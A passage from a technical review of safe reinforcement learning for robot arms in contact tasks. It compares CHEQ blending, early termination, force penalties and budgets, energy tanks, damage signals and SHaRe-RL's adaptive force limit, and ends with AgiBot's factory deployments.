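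Some of CHEQ's benefit probably comes from extra training updates rather than from blending, because faster learning leaves less time to make mistakes. In the car experiments, one version of CHEQ made 20 updates per step instead of one and left the track fewer than 20 times on average during training. An existing method that made the same number of updates without a hand-written controller also failed far less often than standard learning.

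With λ fixed at 0.5, the car failed less often than with the slower-learning version of CHEQ, but it drove considerably worse. The adaptive weight let the policy take over where it had become better than the controller. An engineer who cares only about avoiding failures might still reasonably prefer a small fixed weight.

### Why limits alone can block learning

An untrained policy moves almost at random, so it soon crosses a limit. If it has a 5% chance of doing so at each step and needs 100 steps to reach the workpiece and complete a useful stroke, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its attempts succeed. In the others, the policy learns about approaching the workpiece and being stopped, but hardly anything about polishing.

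If a hand-written controller reduces the risk to 0.5% per step, the share of attempts that reach 100 steps rises to 61%. Because the risk compounds over the steps, a tenfold reduction in risk produces a hundredfold increase in useful attempts. These figures are illustrative, but the same effect would explain why CHEQ could learn under limits where standard learning failed.

The policy could also learn to avoid every force violation by never touching the workpiece. In the lander experiments, Pronovost and colleagues stopped any craft that descended too quickly near the ground, and a method that learned only to avoid stops kept the craft away from the ground altogether. The reward for polishing is meant to prevent such avoidance, but it has no effect until the policy has received some of it.

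Chane-Sane and colleagues met the same obstacle with a simulated four-legged robot that had more than 60 constraints. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot learned nothing and its total reward was zero. Their explanation is that an untrained robot always violates some constraint at the start, so it never receives feedback that would help it improve. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) found that a simulated car learned fastest when nothing ended the attempt early, and slowest when both leaving the track and getting stuck ended it.

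By contrast, *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that ending attempts early speeds up learning, because it shortens them and rules out many bad policies. A good policy should never cross the limit, so time spent learning what to do afterwards is wasted. This seems right when an untrained policy can earn some reward before it is stopped, but it fails when nearly every early attempt ends before earning any, as it did for the robot with 60 constraints.

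Chane-Sane and colleagues' solution was to make most endings partial. A violation cuts the value of all future reward by a fraction

δ = p_max × (size of the violation ÷ largest recent violation)

where p_max is the largest cut that the constraint can cause, and the constraint with the largest δ applies. If an arm exceeds a force limit by 5 N, the largest recent excess is 20 N and p_max is 0.25, the cut is about 6%. A smaller violation costs less, so the robot can learn which direction leads back to safety. With this change it learned to walk, and it exceeded its torque limit for only 0.5% of the time in simulation.

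A partial ending is much easier to accept in simulation than on a real arm, because the arm has to keep going after exceeding 25 N to learn how to recover from 30 N. Chane-Sane and colleagues still fully ended the attempt after a hard foot impact or a collision of the robot's knees or body. They used partial endings for the other constraints and raised p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A similar compromise in polishing might end the attempt at 25 N but only reduce the reward when the tool tilts slightly too far.

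Both kinds of ending respond to each violation separately. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to catching a tumbling object. It points out that gentle behaviour elsewhere in the attempt cannot offset a hard impact, whereas it could under a limit on average force.

### Eight hours on the real arm

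According to Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, nobody had previously evaluated this kind of adaptive blending on a physical robot. Their arm learned to polish effectively over eight hours of training and had five failures. On average, it failed once every 96 minutes, infrequent enough for a person to inspect the tool after each failure.

The policy's weight ended near 0.2, the lowest value the settings allowed. CHEQ's formula sets the weight to its minimum when the critics' disagreement is at or above the upper threshold, so either the disagreement was still high after eight hours or the threshold was too strict for real data. Either way, the hand-written controller supplied about 80% of the weight in each action. The count of five failures is good evidence that a limited learned correction can be trained on hardware, but much weaker evidence about a policy that has taken over most of the control.

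The sample is also small. If failures occur independently, five failures are compatible with a true average of about two to twelve per run. All the hardware evidence comes from one robot and one workpiece. A workpiece with a sharper edge or a deeper curve would change both the contact forces and how well the hand-written controller works. With the final weights, safety depended mostly on that controller.

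The real arm also had problems that did not appear in simulation. One was sensor drift, a gradual change in a reading while the measured quantity stays the same. With a limit of 25 N, a force reading that has drifted 5 N too low allows an actual force of 30 N, while one that has drifted 5 N too high makes the program end attempts at 20 N.

False stops and missed stops affect training differently. Pronovost and colleagues added both to their lander experiments. When false stops interrupted 99% of otherwise successful attempts, the success rate of their own method fell from 99% to 61%. When the system missed 99% of the stops it should have made, the success rate was still 95%. False stops do more harm to learning because they hide everything that would have come later in the attempt, while missed stops only weaken the signal to avoid the limit. But missed stops are clearly worse for the tool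 and the workpiece. Good learning results are therefore no evidence that the force sensor is reading correctly.

The second problem was chattering, a rapid vibration caused by fluctuating stiffness. If the arm is 10 mm from its target and the stiffness jumps from 300 to 1,000 N/m, the spring force jumps from 3 to 10 N without the arm moving, and the energy stored in the virtual spring rises from 0.015 to 0.05 joules. If the stiffness repeatedly rises while the spring is stretched and falls while it is slack, each cycle adds energy and the vibration can sustain itself. Blending could contribute, because changing λ alters the stiffness whenever the policy and the controller propose different values. None of the published limits covers vibration directly, so an arm can chatter against the workpiece while the force stays below 25 N.

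### The cost of a slow check

The control loop also ran more slowly on the real arm, at 20 Hz compared with 50 Hz in simulation. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe give no separate rate for checking the limits, so the checks most likely ran in the same loop. At 0.5 m/s, the arm travels 25 mm between checks at 20 Hz, compared with 10 mm at 50 Hz.

An arm that leaves the box just after a check can therefore be 25 mm outside, a quarter of the box's shortest side, before the program detects this. If the arm then brakes at 5 m/s², an illustrative value, it travels another 25 mm before stopping. Anything the arm must not hit should be at least 50 mm outside the box, or the engineer should make the box smaller.

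The delay matters even more for force, because the workpiece has to be inside the box. Suppose the workpiece stops the arm just after a check, while the target is 25 mm further on. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm then presses with 25 N, the full permitted force, before the program's next check. A reference clamp in the faster controller, as in SERL, would limit this steady force between checks.

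A slow check can also miss an impact. For the 3 kg mass and hard surface in the earlier estimate, the contact lasts about π·√(m/k), or 17 milliseconds. If the program reads the force only once every 50 milliseconds, it misses about two such impacts in three. At 50 Hz, or once every 20 milliseconds, it would miss about one in seven. The program could avoid this by recording the highest force since the last check, if the sensor is fast enough. Otherwise, the count of five failures on the real arm may leave out some hard impacts and is not directly comparable with the 56 in simulation.

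CHEQ gives the policy less weight in unfamiliar situations, but it has no formal guarantee that the blended action will avoid these violations, such as exceeding the 25 N force limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns several models of how the robot might respond and requires an action plan to satisfy the constraints in all of them. The paper proves that training stays safe with high probability under certain regularity conditions, and it reports tests on real robots. The abrupt change from free motion to contact may well break such conditions, so a method of this kind would need separate evidence before anyone relied on it for polishing.

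## Putting force limits into the training objective: insertion tasks

An engineer can also let an attempt continue after a hard contact and penalize the policy for that contact in the training objective. The penalty doesn't reduce the force of the contact that triggers it, so most of the policies described here learned in simulation, where no real parts can be crushed. Only some of them were later used on a real arm.

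### A fixed price or a fixed budget

A force penalty subtracts a charge from the reward:

r = r_task − w × (excess force)

The weight w is the reward subtracted for each newton over the force limit at each step. If w is 0.1 and finishing a second sooner adds 2 to the reward, a policy that exceeds the limit by 10 N for one step to save that second loses 1 and gains 2, for a net reward of 1. The engineer chooses w but learns only afterwards how often the policy exceeds the limit.

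With a constrained objective, the engineer instead decides how much violation to tolerate, and training finds the price. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, write the problem as

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The cost might be 1 for every step above 25 N, or the number of newtons above 25.

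A fixed penalty and a cap on violations differ most when the task changes. If a new connector is stiffer, for example, pushing hard saves more time, so a policy trained with a fixed penalty will exceed the force limit more often. With a cap, the penalty rises until violations are back within the cap, provided that training works as intended.

### How the multiplier sets the price

The usual way to train under a budget is the multiplier method. It alternates between two steps. First, the program improves the policy on J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the multiplier λ is the current price of a violation. Then it adjusts the price:

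λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α sets how fast the price moves. Take a budget of 0.01 violations per step, α = 50 and a starting price of 1. If 5% of the steps in a batch of attempts exceed the force limit, the price rises by 50 × 0.04 = 2, to 3. If the next batch has 3%, the price rises again, to 4, although the policy is improving. At 1% it stays at 4. Even if the violations stop completely, it falls by only 0.5 per batch.

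Because of this lag, the penalty weight is too high by the time the policy meets the budget, and the policy becomes too cautious. The weight then drifts down until violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe these swings and the violations they cause during training. They reduced both by making the weight also respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that results depend heavily on α, so the method replaces one number that is hard to choose with another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) bases the weight on the cost that each attempt incurred, because a learned estimate was biased enough to prevent safe policies.

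Ding and colleagues keep the multiplier and add a penalty on the square of any force above the limit. A squared penalty alone is very small just past the limit. If each extra newton adds 1 unit of reward and an excess of x newtons is penalized by (β/2)x², the policy maximizes its reward by exceeding the limit by 1/β newtons. Reducing that excess to 0.01 N requires β = 100, and very large weights make training unstable. The multiplier adds a penalty per newton that is already nonzero at the limit. After training in simulation, their policy assembled gears on a real arm with a higher success rate and lower peak force, without further training.

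### Why a budget is not a force cap

Suppose a constraint counts each step above 25 N as 1 and limits the average to 0.01 per step. A policy that acts 20 times a second takes 100 steps in five seconds, so it can exceed 25 N once in that time, or 720 times an hour, and still satisfy the constraint.

The constraint also ignores how far the force exceeds the limit, since 26 N and 260 N both incur a cost of 1. Making the cost proportional to the excess force helps only partly, because one step at 100 N over the limit then adds as much as a hundred steps at 1 N over. The violations can even be concentrated in a single attempt. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, 19 attempts without violations followed by one that presses too hard for a full second average out to the permitted cost.

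Discounting weakens the constraint further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200, ten seconds into the attempt, counts only 0.13 times as much as one at the start. In an insertion, the hardest contact often comes near the end, where violations count least.

A limit on average force can favour a policy that breaks more parts. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) simulated pegs that break above 10 N. Their main method averaged 2.7 N and broke no pegs in 500 attempts. A variant that lacked one part of the training averaged only 1.7 N but broke the peg in 8.2% of attempts. It touched the workpiece less often, which lowered its average force without making its contacts gentler.

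A budget of zero would act as a cap for a policy that met it exactly. During training, however, the penalty weight can never fall, because the measured violation is never below zero. Every stray violation raises the weight permanently, and the policy may end up avoiding contact.

The difference between a force budget and a force cap shows up in rare situations. *FORGE-plus* (2026), a simulated assembly system, gives fragile parts a force budget of about 10 N and also clamps the commanded force. In its full pick-and-insert task, the peak force averaged 5.4 N. In attempts that had to recover from a disturbance, such as a wedged or slipped part, the peak force averaged 23 N and reached as high as 48.3 N.

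### Insertion with a force limit as an input

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, September 2026) presents a policy that accepts a different force limit for each task. The force limit works through an ordinary penalty with fixed weights and no multiplier, although the title suggests a constrained objective. The only firm constraint is on the controller's gain, which determines how strongly the arm pulls towards its target.

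The robot is a simulated Franka Research 3 that pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by 17°. The application He and Deng had in mind is timber construction, where angled screws can carry more load than straight ones but jam more easily. Each task sets a limit of 6.5 to 9 N on the force along the hole's axis and a permitted range for the gain. Friction also varies, and the policy has to infer it from the contact.

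A hand-written sequence supplies the basic movement. Sixty times a second, the policy can shift the target by up to 0.5 mm along each axis, choose the speed of advance (7.5 to 22.5 mm/s) and request a gain. The controller then adjusts the requested gain to fit the permitted range, which the policy is not given. This guarantees that the gain stays within its range, but not that the force stays within its limit, because force also depends on friction, alignment and speed.

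He and Deng's policy receives the force limit as an input, an approach that an earlier system, FORGE, introduced. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes FORGE as giving the policy a maximum force and penalising simulated force above it. He and Deng also let the policy choose the gain.

The main penalty starts at 90% of the limit and grows with the square of the force beyond that point. A second one starts at 80%. With the published weights, the two penalties total 2 per step at the limit, about 6 at 10% over and about 48 at 50% over. The penalty for delay is at most 1 per step, and about 0.5 when half the progress remains. At that stage, ignoring a further term that steers the speed, one step at 10% over the limit still increases the total reward if it saves more than 13 steps, or 0.2 seconds.

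He and Deng trained each method five times from different random starts. Each run used 512 simulated arms and about 39 million actions, equivalent to 182 hours on one robot. They then tested three force limits, three gain ranges and four levels of friction. An attempt counted as a success within the limit only if the force stayed below it at every step of the simulation.

| Method | Finished within the force limit | Same, tight limits and high friction | Finished at all | Mean peak force |
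|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Deng's policy | 85.8% | 72.3% | 96.5% | 6.69 N |
| Same, without the force limit as an input | 82.4% | 66.6% | 95.1% | 6.76 N |
| Policy with a simpler force penalty | 73.6% | 51.3% | 93.8% | 6.95 N |
| Policy that sees the gain range but not the force limit | 89.3% | 80.5% | 95.3% | 6.56 N |
| Controller with a fixed gain | 50.1% | 19.3% | 69.7% | 7.14 N |

The paper does not report the number of violations, but its table gives a minimum. The policy finished 96.5% of its 5,760 attempts and stayed within the force limit in 85.8%, so it completed the insertion with too much force in about 11%, or roughly 620 attempts. Some of the unfinished attempts may also have exceeded the limit.

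A policy that did not receive the force limit as an input scored best. According to He and Deng, it was cautious everywhere, and the differences between the learned methods were not statistically significant. The effect of the input was clearer in a separate test at tighter and looser limits. At 6.5 N, the tightest limit used in training, the policy that received the limit stayed within it in 36.9% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for the version without that input. Only the policy with the input advanced more slowly as the limit tightened.

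With the limit set to 5.5 N, below the training range, the policy exceeded it in every attempt but still completed the task in most of them. It had learned to use less force under a lower limit, but not to stop when it could not stay within that limit. For a part that breaks at 5.5 N, truncation or a hard limit in the controller would have been better. When contact was 25% stiffer than in training, the policy stayed within the limit in only 32.5% of attempts.

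Variable gain probably accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. In the hardest conditions, the trained policy's success rate was 53 percentage points higher than the fixed-gain controller's. It fell by 14 points when He and Deng held the gain at the middle of its range but let the policy keep steering the motion. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from the learned speed and small corrections.

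All of these results come from simulation, where the policy received the exact position of the hole and the force between peg and hole, separate from the force of the grip. A real arm would have to estimate both the hole's position and the force between peg and hole.

### Fragile pegs on a real arm

Brown and colleagues provide the hardware evidence that He and Deng lack, but they take a different approach. They left force out of the reward because earlier work had found that including it can make policies overly cautious. If the peg breaks, the attempt fails. Their policy chooses whether to command a position or a force for each direction of movement, so it can press down lightly while it slides the peg sideways in search of the hole.

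They ran more than 1,600 insertions on a Franka Research 3, with 20 N as the breaking point. With the largest error in the estimated hole position, their policy succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 33% for a policy that commanded only positions. The position-only policy also caused the only recorded break. A variable-impedance policy succeeded about as often as theirs, but its average forces were up to about 40% higher and its peak forces were the highest of any method. Letting a policy choose its stiffness therefore does not by itself keep the force low.

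### Predicting a violation: SRL-VIC

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) combines a force penalty with a safety critic, a second network that estimates the risk of an action before the arm carries it out. If the estimated risk is above 0.7, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead.

Their robot feels its way through a maze without a camera. It moves a 30 mm peg along a 50 mm channel and has to push loose objects aside. The task resembles laying cable inside a wall, and the tight fit makes it similar to a long insertion. The policy chooses displacements of up to 30 mm and stiffnesses from 300 to 1,000 N/m. Exceeding the force threshold incurs a 250-point penalty and ends the attempt. The paper does not give the threshold's value.

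The safety critic was trained on 40,018 simulated movements, of which only 185 broke the limit. It discounts future violations by a factor of 0.65 per step, so the risk is 1 when the current action is certain to break the limit but only 0.65, which is below the threshold, when the violation is certain to come one step later. The recovery policy therefore takes over only when a violation is imminent, and an arm that is moving fast may not stop in time.

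In simulation, the combination had fewer violations than the same policy without recovery and completed the task more often than recovery with a fixed stiffness. A fixed stiffness of 300 N/m caused the fewest violations, but the arm got stuck at the obstacles. The final policy completed 100 of 100 simulated tests without a violation, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in four of five attempts, and in six of six after retraining with noise in its sensor readings. These results are encouraging, but they include far too few attempts to estimate how often the arm would press too hard.

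### Limiting energy by planning whole movements

Another way to limit contact is to limit the energy the arm can give out. A system is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. A metal spring is passive, but an arm that behaves like one may not be if its stiffness varies, which is how the polishing arm could keep chattering.

An energy tank prevents this by limiting how much energy the controller can put into the motion. The program starts with a fixed amount, deducts what the controller uses and scales the commands down when little is left. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) explain that the tank also needs a limit on power, the rate at which energy is used, because the arm could otherwise release all the energy in a single burst. They also found that training a policy to save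 energy doesn't guarantee that it will stay within these limits. Only a filter on its commands does, but the filter disturbs the task less if the policy has learned to need it rarely.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combine such a tank with a policy that shapes whole movements. A conventional policy chooses a new velocity at every step, which can make the motion jerky. Theirs adjusts a few numbers that define a smooth curve from start to finish. Before the arm carries out a command, the program multiplies it by a factor s, the largest number up to 1 that satisfies

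s ≤ P_max / p and s ≤ E / (p·Δt)

where p is the power of the command (force times speed), P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a step. With an illustrative limit of 2 W, a push of 20 N at 0.2 m/s has a power of 4 W, so the program halves it to 10 N.

When the arm is stationary, the power is zero whatever the force, so an energy limit does not stop it from pressing a part against a fixture with 200 N. Energy limits suit moving contact and sudden release, but a steady squeeze needs a force limit or a reference clamp. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) cautions that people sometimes treat passivity and safety as the same thing.

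Huang and colleagues tested box pushing and sliding through a maze, not insertion. In the maze, on a real Franka Panda, the whole-movement policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the step-by-step policy in 60%. The force stayed below 8.5 N for 95% of the time with the whole-movement policy, compared with 11.2 N for the step-by-step policy. Both policies used the same energy tank, so the improvement came from the smoother movements. The step-by-step policy got slightly further in the time allowed.

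The arm still exceeded its power limit 2.3% of the time, or almost half a second in a 20-second attempt, compared with 3.1% for the other policy. The program scales the power it expects from a command, but the measured power can be higher when the tool catches on a rough wall.

### The dropped plate

All these methods depend on someone choosing to measure force or energy. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, June 2026) describes a policy trained without such a measurement. In one of its simulated household tasks, an arm holds a plate above a counter and must place it on a target. The reward at each step was the negative distance to the target, with a large bonus for success. The policy learned to drop the plate, because that reduced the distance fastest.

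For example, lowering a plate by 0.3 m at 0.1 m/s takes three seconds. At 20 steps a second and an average distance of 0.15 m, the distance penalties add up to 9. A dropped plate falls the same height in a quarter of a second, and its penalties add up to about 1. Dropping the plate therefore scores about 8 points more, and the bonus also arrives sooner.

Balaji and colleagues then gave every object a health value of 100 and subtracted damage from it. For mechanical damage, the formula is

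damage = Λ × max(α·F_impact + β·F_sustained − threshold, 0)

where F_impact is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, F_sustained is the rest, α and β weight the two kinds of force, and Λ sets how quickly damage accumulates. For the plate, α is 1, β is 0.5, the threshold is 50 and Λ is 10. A 55 N impact costs 50 health points and a 60 N impact destroys the plate.

Subtracting twice the damage from the reward taught the policy to put the plate down gently, and it placed the plate safely in more than 80% of attempts, compared with almost none before. In a second task, moving a cup of water, a similar penalty raised the safe success rate from 20% to 100%. In a third, placing a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects, the rate rose only from 13% to 33%. Training in this third task could only steer an existing policy that had learned from careless demonstrations.

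All these reinforcement learning results come from simulation. Balaji and colleagues tested a real Franka Panda, but with policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. Removing damaging demonstrations from the training data reduced unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of attempts. This is stronger evidence for the damage measure than for the penalty.

### Choosing the weight

An engineer can choose the damage weight by comparing the reward the policy gains from a harmful action with the damage that action causes. In the plate example, dropping the plate gains 8 points and a 55 N impact causes 50 points of damage, so the weight must exceed 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16. If only one drop in ten causes that damage, the weight must exceed 1.6. Rarer damage requires a higher weight, and the policy also needs longer to learn that the damage happens.

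The penalty also has to be large compared with the other terms in the reward. In SRL-VIC, reaching the exit earns 1,000 points and a violation loses 250, but each step also loses 100 times the distance to the exit. If that distance is in metres, an arm stuck half a metre away loses 50 points per step. With SRL-VIC's discount factor of 0.9, staying stuck loses 500 points in total. The arm would lose fewer points by breaking the force limit and ending the attempt, and only the recovery policy works against this.

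A weight that is too high produces a policy that hardly touches anything. The sensible range lies between these two failures, and the practical way to find it is to train with several weights. The comparison should use the highest forces as well as the averages, because the average was so misleading for Brown and colleagues' pegs.

The multiplier method avoids this search but requires a budget. Balaji and colleagues formulate one version of their problem with a damage budget, although their experiments use fixed weights. They count an attempt as safe if every object keeps more than 95 of its 100 health points. A budget of five points per attempt would limit only the average damage, so it would permit a policy that destroys one plate in every twenty.

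### When the damage signal misses a harm

No weight in the training objective can correct for damage that the program doesn't measure. He and Deng limit only the force along the hole's axis, although they note that an angled insertion produces large sideways and turning forces. A peg that wedges against the walls could damage them while the measured force stays below 6.5 N. Training would even encourage the policy to push harder sideways if doing so reduced the axial force.

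In *OOPSIEVERSE*, people set the damage thresholds for each object by hand. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a Λ of 100, so a 40 N impact destroys it. With the default threshold of 30 and Λ of 0.1, the same impact removes only one of 100 health points, and the attempt counts as safe. Anyone who adds a glass but keeps the defaults will train a policy that can break it with almost no penalty.

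The robot's own α is only 0.01, so a 5,000 N impact in line with the arm's acceleration counts as 50, below the robot's threshold of 70. Only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used models heat and liquids, so a policy trained in the other is not penalized for spilling water on a laptop. The published settings include values for household objects and the robot but not for people.

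In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend specifying several force measures, including the peak, the rate of change and the impulse (force multiplied by time), with separate limits for fragile surfaces. An engineer can also keep one or two of these out of the objective and use them only to test the finished policy. In He and Deng's task, an engineer could record the sideways force to check whether the policy had become gentler or had only shifted the load to a direction the objective didn't penalize.

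## Force limits in industrial assembly: SHaRe-RL and AgiBot

An arm that learns on real industrial parts needs a force limit that works during each contact, because a penalty only changes later attempts. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann et al., 2025) describes an arm that learned to insert industrial connectors under a force limit that is loose in free motion and tightens on contact. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, has deployed reinforcement learning on a customer's production line but has published much less about how it limits force.

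### The connector task

The arm is a UR3e, a small industrial arm with a force sensor in its wrist. It inserts a module of a Harting connector, a plug for industrial equipment, into an opening with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Engineers script most of the assembly. The arm lowers the module until it touches the housing, and a learned step then aligns it with the opening. A scripted press snaps the module into place.

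During the learned step, the policy sets the sideways velocity in two directions and the rotation speed about one axis, ten times a second. The controller presses down with a constant force that the policy cannot change. This is itself a safeguard, because the policy cannot press harder even if doing so would make it succeed more often.

Training follows HIL-SERL, with 20 demonstrations and live corrections, except that the SpaceMouse moves the arm only along the axes that the policy controls.

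### A limit that depends on the measured force

For each axis, the controller computes

F_lim = α(|F_measured|) · F_max

where F_max is a fixed upper bound and α is a number that equals 1 when the sensor reads zero and falls as the reading rises. A controller running at 500 Hz applies this limit to the commanded force before passing it to the robot's own force controller. In free motion the limits are 7 N and, for rotation, 2 N·m. In contact they shrink to 2 N and 0.4 N·m.

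Unlike SERL's reference clamp, this limit can be tight in contact without slowing free motion, but it needs a force sensor. The limit on rotation also helps. In the earlier example of a jammed peg, cutting the torque from 4 to 0.4 N·m would reduce the force on each wall from 200 N to 20 N.

### Where the force settles

The limit forms a loop, because the measured force sets the limit and the limit affects the next force. To analyse it, Stranghöner and colleagues assume rigid contact, in which each measured force equals the previous command. In the worst case the policy always commands as much as it may, so each measured force equals the previous limit:

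F_next = α(F) · F_max

The force is in balance at the value F* where F_next equals F. Whether it settles there depends on how steeply the limit falls. The condition is

|α′(F*)| · F_max < 1

where α′ is the slope of the curve. If the force is slightly above F* in one cycle, it will be below F* in the next. The condition makes the second error smaller than the first, so the errors die out.

Two illustrative curves that are not from the paper, both with F_max = 50 N, show the difference. With α = 1/(1 + F/10), the balance point satisfies F² + 10F − 500 = 0, which gives 17.9 N. From first contact, the force goes through 50, 8.3, 27.3, 13.4, 21.4 and 15.9 N and settles near 17.9 N. The left side of the condition is 0.64, so each error is about two thirds of the previous one.

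With α = exp(−F/10), the balance point is lower, at 13.3 N, but the left side of the condition is now 1.33, so a small error grows by a third in every cycle. From first contact, the force goes 50, 0.3, 48.3 and 0.4 N, then keeps alternating between about 48 N and 0.4 N. An engineer who calculated only the balance point would not predict the repeated 48 N peaks.

The paper's own curve is an exponential with a floor:

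α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) · exp(−F/θ)

Here θ sets how quickly the limit tightens, and α_min keeps it above zero. With F_max = 50 N, θ = 10 N and α_min = 0.2, the limit never drops below 10 N. The balance point rises to 17.2 N, the left side of the condition falls to 0.72 and the force settles. In this example, any floor above about 5 N would be enough for the force to settle.

The floor also matters at the much lower forces in the experiment. If 2 N is the balance point and F_max is 7 N, an exponential without a floor gives 1.25 and oscillates. Adding a floor of 1 N, and adjusting θ to keep the balance at 2 N, lowers the value to 0.90.

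Real contact is less abrupt than this model. If the measured force moves only halfway to its new value in each cycle, the unstable example settles at 13.3 N, because the lag absorbs most of each correction. A pure delay would not stabilize it, since the force would still alternate, only more slowly. An engineer who meets the condition therefore has some margin when the contact is soft.

### What the limit leaves open

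Stranghöner and colleagues describe the interaction forces as provably bounded. The proof covers the force the controller commands and the value at which it settles under ideal conditions. At first contact the limit is still 7 N, because the sensor has not yet measured anything, but the moving arm also has momentum. By the earlier impact estimate, a 3 kg mass hitting a hard surface at 0.05 m/s produces a peak of about 27 N. The controller runs about eight cycles during such an impact, so it can stop pushing but can't remove the momentum in time, which makes the speed of the scripted approach as important as the limit.

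The force sensor is the other weak point, because its noise was about ±2 N, as large as the force limit in contact. With the 1 N floor from the example above, if the true force is 2 N, a reading of zero raises the limit to 7 N for that cycle, and a reading of 4 N lowers it to 1.2 N. Each such error lasts only a few milliseconds, and the errors largely average out. In the published recording, brief peaks died away and the force converged to the intended value.

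A constant error would be worse. If the sensor read 2 N too low throughout, the balance point in the same example would rise from 2 N to about 3.1 N and would no longer be stable. The sensor on the polishing arm in Aachen drifted, so the fault is realistic. Zeroing the sensor before every attempt, while the arm is touching nothing, would remove most of this error.

### Three hours of training

Stranghöner and colleagues gave each method three hours on the real arm and repeated the training three times. At the start of each attempt, they shifted the connector at random, typically by 5 mm and 10°, and added a constant 2 cm offset to simulate a calibration error. The policy received a reward only for a successful insertion. They tested each trained policy on 20 attempts without human help.

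| Method | Success rate | Time per insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 95% | 5.4 s |
| Imitation with live corrections | 80% | 7.4 s |
| SHaRe-RL without live corrections | 45% | 7.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without demonstrations or corrections | 35% | 7.9 s |
| SHaRe-RL without camera images | 10% | 8.8 s |
| Learning without scripted steps or human help | 5% | 8.9 s |
| Skilled person steering the arm | 100% | 6.5 s |

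The policy became faster than the person who taught it. People using the SpaceMouse tended to align one axis at a time, while the policy learned to align several at once. Human corrections took 9.7 minutes, and by the end of training the policy no longer needed them.

A 95% success rate over three runs of 20 attempts is 57 successes out of 60, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. This is a strong result for three hours of practice, but it is not yet enough for production, since Stranghöner and colleagues say that industrial assembly demands near-zero failure rates.

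The researchers also tested the effect of the force limit, which the SERL and HIL-SERL papers did not do for their clamp. People steering the arm under the adaptive limit succeeded in all 50 attempts and took 6.5 seconds on average. When the limit was instead fixed at the settled contact force throughout, the success rate fell to 78% and the average time rose to 8.7 seconds. The comparison used human operators, and it does not show how a policy would have learned under a fixed limit of 7 N or how many connectors that limit would have damaged.

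### AgiBot's pilot at Longcheer

On November 2, 2025, AgiBot (2025) announced that it had deployed a "Real-World Reinforcement Learning" system on a pilot production line with Longcheer Technology, a contract manufacturer of tablets and phones. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), AgiBot said that robots could learn a new skill on the factory floor within tens of minutes and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation.

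Those are announcements, not measurements that an outsider could check. The Robot Report's article doesn't identify the task or give the number of attempts. According to the article, the validation took place under "near-production conditions", which is a weaker claim than routine production.

AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, is the lead author of SERL, so he knows reference clamping well. It would still be a guess to conclude that the company's factory robots use it.

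### The production deployment of 2026

In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced that its G2 robots were working on Longcheer's tablet production lines in Nanchang. The G2, which has two arms on a wheeled base, picks up tablets, places them in test fixtures and sorts them by test result. This material handling probably tolerates larger errors than connector assembly does. AgiBot reports placing accuracy in millimetres, while the Harting connector has a clearance of a few tenths of a millimetre.

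The company reported a rate of up to 310 tablets an hour, a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds, a success rate above 99% and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation. It also broadcast an eight-hour shift. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error. *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, by the Xinhua reporter Yi, reports "no major failure" and a success rate above 99.5%, which would allow up to 11 failures in 2,283 tasks. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different ways of counting small errors. It is also unclear what counts as a task. Completing 2,283 tasks in eight hours means one every 12.6 seconds, which is faster than the stated cycle, so a task cannot be a full cycle by one robot.

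By May the line had eight robots, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). In June AgiBot broadcast their work over six days. AGIBOT (2026) later reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the same run as "continuous 24/7 prototype validation", although six full days would have been 144 hours.

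The broadcasts are better evidence than a press release because anyone could watch the robots work, but the totals are AgiBot's own. Gasgoo points out that the public material doesn't fully show how long the robots take to recover from a fault or how many engineers support them. The success rate is also little evidence of how much force the robots used, since pressing a tablet into its fixture with 60 N would presumably count as a success if the tablet survived.

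### Whether the robots learn during production

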